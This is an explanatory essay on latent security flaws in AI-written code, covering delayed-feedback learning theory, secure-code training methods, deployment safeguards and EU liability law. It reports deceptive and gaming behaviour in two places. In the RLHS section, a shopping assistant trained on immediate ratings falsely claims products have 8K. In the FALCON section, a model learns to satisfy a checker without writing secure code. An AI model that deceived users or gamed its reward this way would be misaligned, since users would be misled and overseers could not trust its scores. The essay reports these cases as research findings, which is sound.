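Learning from mistakes after release works best when no single mistake matters much. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the system makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, its developers add those cases to the training data and it improves. By assumption, the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm, so they don't have to foresee every difficult case before release. The argument also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control away from people.

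The formal version uses three quantities:

- $T$ is the number of decisions the system makes. For a coding agent, one decision could be one finished program.
- $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can cost, compared with the best available choice.
- $k$ is the feedback delay, counted in decisions. By the time the system makes decision $t+k$, its developers have trained it on everything up to decision $t$.

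Christiano's target is a total loss of at most

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

relative to an aligned model, meaning one that is about as capable and does what its overseers want. The $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working and learning.

To see where the target comes from, imagine a run in which the aligned model makes every decision. Now hand the decisions over to the real model one at a time, starting with the first. Each handover changes the total value by the difference between the two models' choices at that step, so the total loss is

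$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\right].$$

Here $y_t$ is the real model's output, $y_t^*$ is the aligned model's, and $U_t(y)$ is the expected value of delivering $y$ at step $t$ and leaving all later decisions to an aligned model. If the training reward measures $U_t$ correctly, training reduces exactly this sum. If the training loss is also *convex* (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could get stuck), the sum stays within the target by standard results in *online learning*, the theory of systems that learn while they work.

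The training losses of neural networks are not convex, so training can be imperfect. Christiano argues informally that this would hold back both the aligned model and the model it is compared with, so the comparison should still be roughly fair.

### How long a delay is too long?

The total loss over $T$ decisions can't exceed $\rho T$, whatever the system does. Christiano's target of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is therefore informative only if it is smaller than $\rho T$, which requires $T$ to exceed $k^2$.

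Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions a day. If developers learn of each flaw after one day, $k$ is 1,000, and $T$ has to exceed a million decisions, or 2.7 years of work. If they learn after 2.1 years, the average lifetime of bugs in the Linux kernel, $k$ is about 767,000, and $T$ has to exceed 590 billion decisions, or 1.6 million years of work.

For convex losses, theorists have proved a much better guarantee. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the best possible loss under a constant delay as

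$$O(\rho\sqrt{kT}),$$

when $\rho$ sets the scale of the losses. This beats $\rho T$ as soon as $T$ exceeds $k$. Nobody can improve on it in general, because *Improved Regret for Bandit Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2024) cites a proof that some problems force a loss of about this size on any learner.

| Time until the guarantee falls | One-day delay | 2.1-year delay |
|---|---|---|
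| $\rho k\sqrt{T}$: below $\rho T$ | 2.7 years | 1.6 million years |
| $\rho k\sqrt{T}$: to a tenth of $\rho T$ | 274 years | 161 million years |
| $\rho\sqrt{kT}$: below $\rho T$ | 1 day | 2.1 years |
| $\rho\sqrt{kT}$: to a tenth of $\rho T$ | 100 days | 210 years |

These figures ignore constants, and they are worst-case guarantees rather than forecasts. A real model might learn to avoid a flaw from the first few reports of it. But even the better guarantee is weak over a realistic period. With a 2.1-year delay, it still allows 46% of the worst possible loss after ten years.

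Real delays vary, and a few very long ones can matter more than many short ones. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, prove a bound of roughly

$$\sqrt{T+d_{\text{tot}}}$$

for convex losses, where $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all the delays. With a constant delay, that sum is about $kT$, which gives the same result as before. For the kernel bugs, the sum therefore depends on the 2.1-year average and not on the much shorter median.

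These bounds assume that the learner eventually finds out how its other options would have done. Developers usually learn only how the program they released has fared. For that case, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, prove a bound with the same delay term, $\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}}$, plus another term:

$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{n},$$

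where $n$ is the number of quantities the learner adjusts. A neural network with a billion adjustable weights would need about $10^{18}$ decisions before this term fell below $T$. The theory helps to explain why delay is costly, but it can't guarantee that a real coding model will learn in time.

### What an adversary changes

The low-stakes argument depends on losses arriving gradually enough for retraining to keep up. Suppose that 1% of the model's 1,000 daily outputs are importers with the same flaw, and that each successful attack costs $10,000. In 2.1 years the model writes about 7,670 of them. If they failed by accident, one at a time, the developers would learn of the flaw from the first few failures. An attacker who finds the flaw can attack all 7,670 on the same night and cause $77 million of damage before anyone retrains the model. Retraining afterwards improves later importers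 but doesn't fix the ones already in use.

An attacker can also raise $\rho$ when many people share one output. If the agent writes the importer for a library that a million machines use, that decision can do a million times as much damage as writing an importer for one machine. Christiano notes that the target is meaningful only if $\rho k$, the total damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

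Flaws that defenders never find provide no training signal, however long developers wait. These flaws do no harm if attackers don't find them either. But if an attacker finds one and exploits it quietly, the importer is still labeled a success in the training data, and retraining may make the flaw more common. The resulting loss grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss doesn't shrink as $T$ increases.

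Christiano accepts part of this difficulty, agreeing that nobody can calculate $U_t$ exactly because the best decision may depend on facts for which feedback takes years. The aim must then be to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. For the importer, this means scoring the code as soon as the agent writes it, based on the likely damage from future attacks. The developers no longer have to wait, but the scorer has to foresee the attack, as the judge in a debate between models does.

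Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, discussed the low-stakes assumption with Christiano in the comments. Shah didn't expect it to hold in practice and saw it as a way to set aside the problem of unfamiliar inputs temporarily. Shah suggested researchers could just as well assume that the AI system is trying to maximise the true reward. Christiano replied that this has no clear meaning when several rewards fit all the training examples but disagree about a new case. They eventually agreed that the main advantage of the low-stakes assumption is that it concerns the world the system works in, not the system itself.

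An owner can therefore check the assumption separately for each use. An importer that one office runs on its own files may well be low-stakes, while the same importer in a widely shared library is not. Christiano added that the assumption doesn't justify a training method that itself creates high stakes. Letting one model write a large share of the world's importers might create such stakes.

### Training on outcomes that are already known

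Developers can avoid the wait by training on old decisions whose outcomes people already know. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with news events. They froze a news archive at a past date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, and had a model give probabilities. A second model, which could read later news, looked up the answers. The reward was

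$$y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster earns the most on average under this rule by reporting its honest estimate. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% scores −0.92 and a forecast of 90% scores −2.30, so false confidence is expensive.

The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training cut its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and halved the gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size. The original model was a weak starting point, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, but the gain carried over from machine-written questions to human-written ones.

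The outcomes in this experiment arrived within days or weeks. The team also trained only on past events, so it has not tested a model that keeps learning from its own decisions after release.

A developer could try the same method on latent flaws by showing a model an old version of a program and asking how likely it was that somebody would report a particular kind of flaw within four years. Turtel and colleagues used only events settled after the model's original training data ended, so that the model couldn't remember the answers. The security version would also need recent discoveries, but the code could be decades old, so flaws that took years to surface could still be used for training. The trained forecaster could then score new code immediately.

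However, the labels would systematically undercount flaws. If flaws stay hidden for four years on average, more than a third are still hidden after four years, and the code containing them would be labeled sound. People also wrote most of the old code, and their mistakes may differ from those of current models. The forecaster would also learn which flaws people tend to find, while a capable attacker looks for the ones they miss. The news questions did not involve an opponent trying to defeat the forecasting model.

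### Simulating the outcome

A developer can also have a model simulate what happens after an output is accepted. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on assistants that give advice, including one for shoppers. Developers often train assistants on ratings that people give right after a conversation. In the paper's simulations, training on such ratings led the shopping assistant to mislead customers. When a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, the assistant claimed that two of the three options had it, although none did. Customers became more satisfied during training but actually benefited less.

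The team then delayed the rating. After each conversation, a simulated customer decided whether to buy, a language model simulated the result, and the customer rated the assistant knowing that result. The assistant can still influence the purchase, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution, so raising false hopes no longer earns a better rating. The simulation can be imperfect, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

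Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two assistants:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and the cheapest suitable product scored 1. The two assistants were almost equally popular at first, so an overseer who relied on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

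The model trained with simulated hindsight also improved on general tests of truthfulness, flattery and privacy, even though it was trained only on shopping tasks. The model trained on immediate ratings got slightly worse on most of these tests.

Latent flaws are harder to train on. The shopping simulation had a hidden table of each product's true features, but no such table exists for the importer. The importer would work well in a simulated year of ordinary use and earn a high rating. The simulation would expose the flaw only if it included an attacker able to find it. Simulated hindsight removes a model's incentive to make bad work look good, but it can't supply information that the simulator lacks. Liang and colleagues also expect long, multi-stage processes to need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

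### Attacking the code during training

Running attacks on code during training cuts the feedback delay from years to minutes for flaws those attacks can find. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) trained a coding agent this way. The agent received a reward of 0.5 for code that passed only the hidden functional tests and 1 for code that also passed the hidden security tests. Some of the tasks came from real vulnerabilities, so the agent trained on flaws that people had originally found late.

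The agent made eight attempts at each task, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. If seven attempts contain a flaw and one doesn't, the agent learns to write more code like the eighth. If all eight contain the same flaw, their scores are equal and it learns nothing. For unsafe file uploads, none of the agent's attempts succeeded during training. The team therefore also tried giving a copy of the model a hint about the likely weakness and training the original to imitate the copy's choices.

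Tests that run the code take a lot of work to build, and some researchers have used a model that reads the code instead. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a model to detect whether code contained a particular weakness. Even though they specified which weakness to look for, only 59% of the code it flagged was vulnerable, and it missed 19% of the vulnerable code. Training a small coding model with rewards from this detector raised its average score for secure, working code from 32.5% to 35.8%. Two earlier training methods had lowered that score to about 20%, because their models wrote safer code that often didn't work.

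Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. In their system, FALCON, an attacker model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs. The system runs the scripts, discards any that only fake a successful attack, and applies fixed rules to the program's behavior. The team trained two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, using different security rewards. Half of the total reward always came from functional tests.

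| Security reward | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and one of the other two | 52.0–57.3% | 70.9–77.3% |

The table gives the models' scores for writing code that both worked and was secure, measured on tests they had not trained on. Every model's reward rose during training. But when the smaller model trained on the static analyser or the learned judge alone, its score on the separate tests eventually fell while its reward kept rising. It was learning to satisfy the checker without writing better code. Adding a second checker of the same kind didn't fix this, but adding attacks did.

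Running the code also makes the judge's task easier. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time when it judged security from the source code, and 88% of the time when it judged from a record of what the program did under attack.

FALCON still depends on the attacker trying the right input. During training, code gets the full security score unless an attack visibly succeeds, even if the system has no usable evidence. If the attacker never tries a file name that points outside the folder, the vulnerable importer gets the same reward as the repaired one. Le and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also warn that a model may learn to resist only the prepared attacks, which they reused throughout training.

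### Training the attacker too

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist them, so some researchers train an attacker at the same time. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues trained a code reviewer against an attacker that hid known kinds of weakness in working code (*Peer Pressure*, 2026). The attacker earned a reward only if the code passed its tests, a real attack on the code succeeded, and the attacker fooled the reviewer.

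An attacker's attempts can also become repetitive. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to resist harmful requests. An attacker trained alone settled on a few patterns, such as requests for disinformation campaigns, while one trained alongside an improving defender continued to produce varied attacks.

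The attacker's incentives matter as well. A model that writes both the code and the tests can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests. *Code-A1* (2026) avoided this by using separate models for coding and testing, and rewarding the tester for every defect it exposed. The coding model did at least as well as models trained on human-written tests. But the experiment concerned ordinary bugs, so it doesn't show that this arrangement would produce secure code.

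### Do the lessons carry over to new attacks?

Reviewers that train against an attacker lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar programs. Pahwa and colleagues' reviewer reached 87.0% accuracy on the application it had trained on and 64.8% on four others, where guessing would give 50%. Training against an attacker that didn't adapt gave 60.8% on those four, so adaptation added only four points. Training on more applications and more kinds of weakness raised the result to 67.6%. The attacker learned new ways to hide weaknesses, but the researchers had fixed the list of weaknesses before training. The experiment did not include flaws that depend on several steps.

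Tests on new kinds of weakness are rarer. The *SecPI* (April 2026) researchers knew of no earlier method of training models to write secure code that had been shown to generalise strongly from one kind of weakness to another. They also noted that such tests are hard to design because the standard categories overlap.

Wang, Peng and their team tried one in September. They picked out benchmark tasks involving categories that their training data didn't contain, and compared the agent before and after training with security tests:

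| | SusVibes (78 tasks) | BaxBench (140 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 20.5% → 33.3% | 31.4% → 39.3% |
| Works and is secure | 7.7% → 15.4% | 10.7% → 17.9% |
| Share of working code that is secure | 38% → 46% | 34% → 45% |

BaxBench asks agents to write the server side of web applications from scratch. The agent produced secure, working code more often on both benchmarks, but more than half of its gain on SusVibes came from writing working code more often. The last row, which improved by 8 to 11 points, is therefore the better measure of what the agent learned about security. The version with hints did better on SusVibes, reaching 19.2%, and was the only one for which the team reported a statistically significant security gain there.

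At least one of the categories absent from the training data, unsafe file uploads, was new only in name. The team itself describes it as similar to path traversal, the importer's flaw, which the agent had practised. An agent that learns to check where a file will end up can apply that lesson to both. This is useful, but it is a much weaker result than resisting an attack that nobody had thought of during training.

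After nine rounds of retraining, the Go program KataGo rarely lost to attackers it had already faced, but new ones could still beat it. This suggests caution about expecting training on known flaws to protect a model against new ones.

In a stricter test, developers would train the model only on vulnerabilities published before a cutoff date and test it on later ones. The model's original training data would also have to end before the cutoff. Developers would report separate results for flaws that needed a technique nobody had described by the cutoff. Turtel and colleagues already separate their news questions by date, and AI tools now find enough flaws to supply the test cases.

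## What limits the harm when a flaw is found too late?

Strict limits on what a program can do are the best general protection against a flaw that nobody has found, because they work without anyone knowing what the flaw is. Releasing a program in stages works well against accidental failures, but an attacker can defeat it by waiting for the last stage. Developers can also prevent whole classes of flaw. In Android, for example, Google found one memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust code, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++.

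### Isolation and least privilege

*Isolation* means running a program where it can't reach the rest of the system, and *least privilege* means giving it only the permissions its job needs. The owner of the document importer could run it under an account that can write to only one folder and has no network access. A malicious file name would still make the importer try to write outside that folder, but the operating system would block the attempt, as it would for any other attack with the same aim.

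An attacker can still damage whatever is inside the folder, and may get out of it through a second flaw, in the isolation itself. An attacker who knows the importer's flaw can wait for a way past the isolation as long as the first flaw stays unfixed. If the chance of obtaining one is 10% each month, the chance of having one within a year is 72%. Owners can also weaken the isolation after release, for instance by letting the importer email a summary of each archive.

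Isolation can work inside a program's memory too. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes a flaw in an image library that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. Android's default memory manager puts *guard pages*, areas that no program may touch, around some blocks. Writing past the end therefore crashed the program, which made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped developers find it before public release. They would have responded faster if the crash reports had made the cause clear.

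### Staged release and rollback

In a *staged release*, the owner gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for trouble, and then gives it to more. If something goes wrong, the owner can *roll back* by returning users to the previous version.

Suppose a new version of the importer reaches a million installations over four weeks, and the owner never stops the release. The table compares an accidental flaw, which makes one installation in 1,000 fail each week, with a flaw that an attacker discovers in the first week and saves for later.

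| Week | Installations | Accidental failures that week | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 100,000 | about 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 500,000 | about 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | up to 1,000,000 |

With the accidental flaw, the owner sees about ten failures in the first week and rolls back, so 990,000 installations never receive the bad version. If the flaw is instead one that an attacker can exploit, the attacker gains 100 times as many targets by waiting for the full rollout, and the owner sees no failures for three weeks, just as if the new version were sound.

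How much the quiet weeks should reassure the owner depends on how many attackers would wait. Say the owner initially puts the chance that an attacker has a usable flaw at 10%. If half of such attackers would strike early, three quiet weeks reduce that chance to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9}\approx5\%.$$

If all of them would wait, it stays at 10%.

An attacker who waits three weeks risks somebody else finding the flaw, but the chance of losing it this way is less than 1% if others find 15% of such flaws each year. If the attacker's gain is proportional to the number of installations, waiting would stop being worthwhile only if the release took about 28 years. Some attackers have less reason to wait, because they can handle only a few victims or want a particular target that already has the new version.

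The owner can make the early stages more useful by having a red team attack the new version while few people depend on it. But when the new version contains a security fix, staging leaves the last users to receive it exposed for three more weeks, on top of the usual patching delays.

Rolling back to an earlier version is quick for an online service, but it can't recover stolen documents. It also helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw, and many flaws survive years of new versions. An attacker can wait until rollback is impractical because the owner has changed the format of stored data or retired the old version. Owners of immutable smart contracts can't roll back at all.

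### Several versions of the same program

An owner can also commission several versions of a program and accept the answer that most of them give. This is called *N-version programming*, and it works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in 1986, using versions written by 27 programmers at two universities, and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain.

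In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used the same specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and varied the agent, the model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance check of 200 random cases. They then ran those 48 programs on a million more cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

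Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they lie nearly in a line.

Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one very bad version produced 56% of the single-version failures. Without it, the single-version average would have been 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

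*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages or instructions. The study's twelve models are mostly old, but newer ones may share mistakes too.

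Failures overlapped even more on *edge cases*, such as the largest permitted input, which an attacker is likely to try. Neither experiment included an attacker, who would need only one input that makes most of the versions fail. Disagreements between versions can reveal a flaw to the owner during early use, but an attacker who saves the unusual input for later causes no disagreement in that period.

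Another approach is to run different versions on different machines, so that a flaw in one version affects only the machines running that version. An attacker can respond by finding a flaw in each version before attacking.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Attackers can't exploit a flaw that was never in the code. C and C++ let a program read or write memory it shouldn't access, while Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do so. Google adopted Rust for new Android code and kept much of the old code. According to The Hacker News (2025), memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

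The image-library flaw that the guard pages stopped is the only one found in 5 million lines of Rust. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, about 5,000 times lower than the historical rate for C and C++, though Vander Stoep claims only that it is more than 1,000 times lower. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if nine more are hidden, the rate would be about 500 times lower than for C and C++.

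Adopting Rust does not seem to have slowed Google's developers. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Rollbacks mostly reflect problems that somebody noticed, so they are weak evidence about latent flaws. Google compared similar-sized changes made by overlapping groups of developers, but the tasks may still have differed.

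Rust doesn't remove every memory flaw. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked *unsafe*, where programmers can do things the compiler can't check, and the image-library flaw was in one of them.

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety flaws. An importer written in Rust can still put a file in the wrong folder, and a Rust program can still print a password or skip a permission check. In LSCBench, the benchmark of AI-written code described earlier, agents produced working, secure code far more often on memory-safety tasks than on tasks about exposing private information. A memory-safe language therefore removes flaws that agents already avoid relatively often, but leaves some that they rarely avoid.

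Developers can handle some other classes of flaw the same way. If the only file-writing function the importer can use refuses to write outside a chosen folder, the agent that writes the importer no longer has to remember the check.

### Warranties, withheld payment and insurance

Buyers can also give suppliers a reason to care about flaws found after acceptance. Under a *warranty*, the supplier promises to repair or pay for defects that appear within a set period. The buyer can withhold part of the price until that period ends.

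Suppose a security test costs the supplier $100 and lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 20%. The buyer withholds $1,000 and keeps it if a flaw comes to light within $t$ years. If flaws surface after 4.1 years on average, as in the large open-source projects discussed earlier, the test saves the supplier an expected

$$0.3\times\left(1-e^{-t/4.1}\right)\times\$1{,}000.$$

The test saves the supplier $65 with a one-year period, which doesn't justify running it, and $211 with a five-year period, which does (ignoring interest). But many people search those projects for flaws, and probably nobody is searching a private importer. If only a tenth as many flaws surface, the test saves the supplier just $21, even with a five-year period. Buyers who withhold payment should therefore pay somebody to look for flaws before they release the money.

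The amount withheld also can't exceed the price, and a single flaw can do far more damage than that. Insurance can cover larger losses, and insurers can give suppliers an immediate reason to run security tests by charging less to those that do. But insurers normally rely on their customers not all having losses at once, and an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used library can attack thousands of those customers on the same day.

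### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Some of them already apply. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers that learn of an attack exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
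- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

Manufacturers send these reports to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the website was running by 14 September. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. To encourage reporting, the Act provides that notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability.

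The reporting duty covers products already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. But the duty begins only when the manufacturer learns of an attack, and the Act does not require manufacturers to search old products for flaws. The reports therefore come too late for the first victims, though they may protect later ones.

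Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must keep each security update available for at least ten years. If flaws in these products last as long as those in the open-source projects, about 30% will still be hidden after five years. The Act covers products that manufacturers place on the market, so it does not require a company to maintain an importer that an agent wrote purely for the company's own use.

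### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products and counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while earlier ones stay under the previous directive. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows it is likely.

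Manufacturers can't reduce their liability by pointing out that an attacker also caused the damage. This matters for latent flaws because an attacker is nearly always involved. Manufacturers also can't use a contract to exclude liability to the injured person.

Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This test also covers the time when the product is still under the manufacturer's control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A manufacturer may therefore find the defence harder to use once better AI tools can find the flaw. Countries can also restrict the defence.

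Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. In the open-source projects, about a tenth of flaws lasted nearly ten years or longer, so the ten-year limit would exclude relatively few.

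The rules on which kinds of damage are covered are stricter. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data, along with losses that follow from these. Property and data used only for work aren't covered. An office that loses its business files through a flawed importer would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

Under the directive, a company that sells an importer written by an AI agent is the importer's manufacturer. The directive has no specific rule on whether the agent's developer shares the liability.

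### Can a penalty years later change today's checks?

A future penalty doesn't directly affect the AI system that wrote the code, because the system doesn't bear the penalty and may no longer be in use by then. The penalty can work only by influencing the people who choose the acceptance checks and training rewards.

Delay weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. At an interest rate of 10%, a possible $1 million claim in eight years is equivalent to $467,000 today. If the company also has a 10% chance of closing each year, it has a 43% chance of surviving to pay, which lowers the figure to about $200,000. A $100 test that reduces the chance of the claim by one percentage point is then worth about $2,000 to the company. The chance that a victim discovers the flaw and brings a claim probably matters more than the delay.

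Companies also have to know the rules exist. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by the security vendor Greenbone, cites an industry survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act.

Duties that apply before release will probably affect checks more directly. From December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to assess security risks while designing a product and to document the assessment. An authority can ask to see that document even if nobody ever attacks the product. The checks' quality will still depend on whether the assessment includes the right attacks.

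Insurance could also make businesses bear the cost earlier. The law blog Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to make sure their policies match the directive's wider liability and longer time limits. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on whether such insurance is available.

### When the maintainer is a volunteer

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's library into a product it sells, the company is liable to anyone injured through a flaw in that library. If nobody sells a product containing the library, an injured user may have no claim against anyone under the directive.

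The Cyber Resilience Act likewise puts most of the work on companies. A manufacturer must take care when choosing open-source components. If it finds a flaw in one, it must report the flaw to the maintainers, repair it in its own product, and share any fix it writes with them. Organisations that support open-source projects, which the Act calls *stewards*, also have reporting duties, but only to the extent that they are involved in development, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

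A small company that supplies a software component can also agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from it after compensating an injured person. The agreement doesn't stop an injured person from claiming against either of them.

Volunteers may still end up with more work, because more companies will have to report flaws to them and someone has to review every report and proposed fix. The maintainers of curl already struggle with this. Sharing fixes will help, but the Act does not require companies to pay volunteers for reviewing them.
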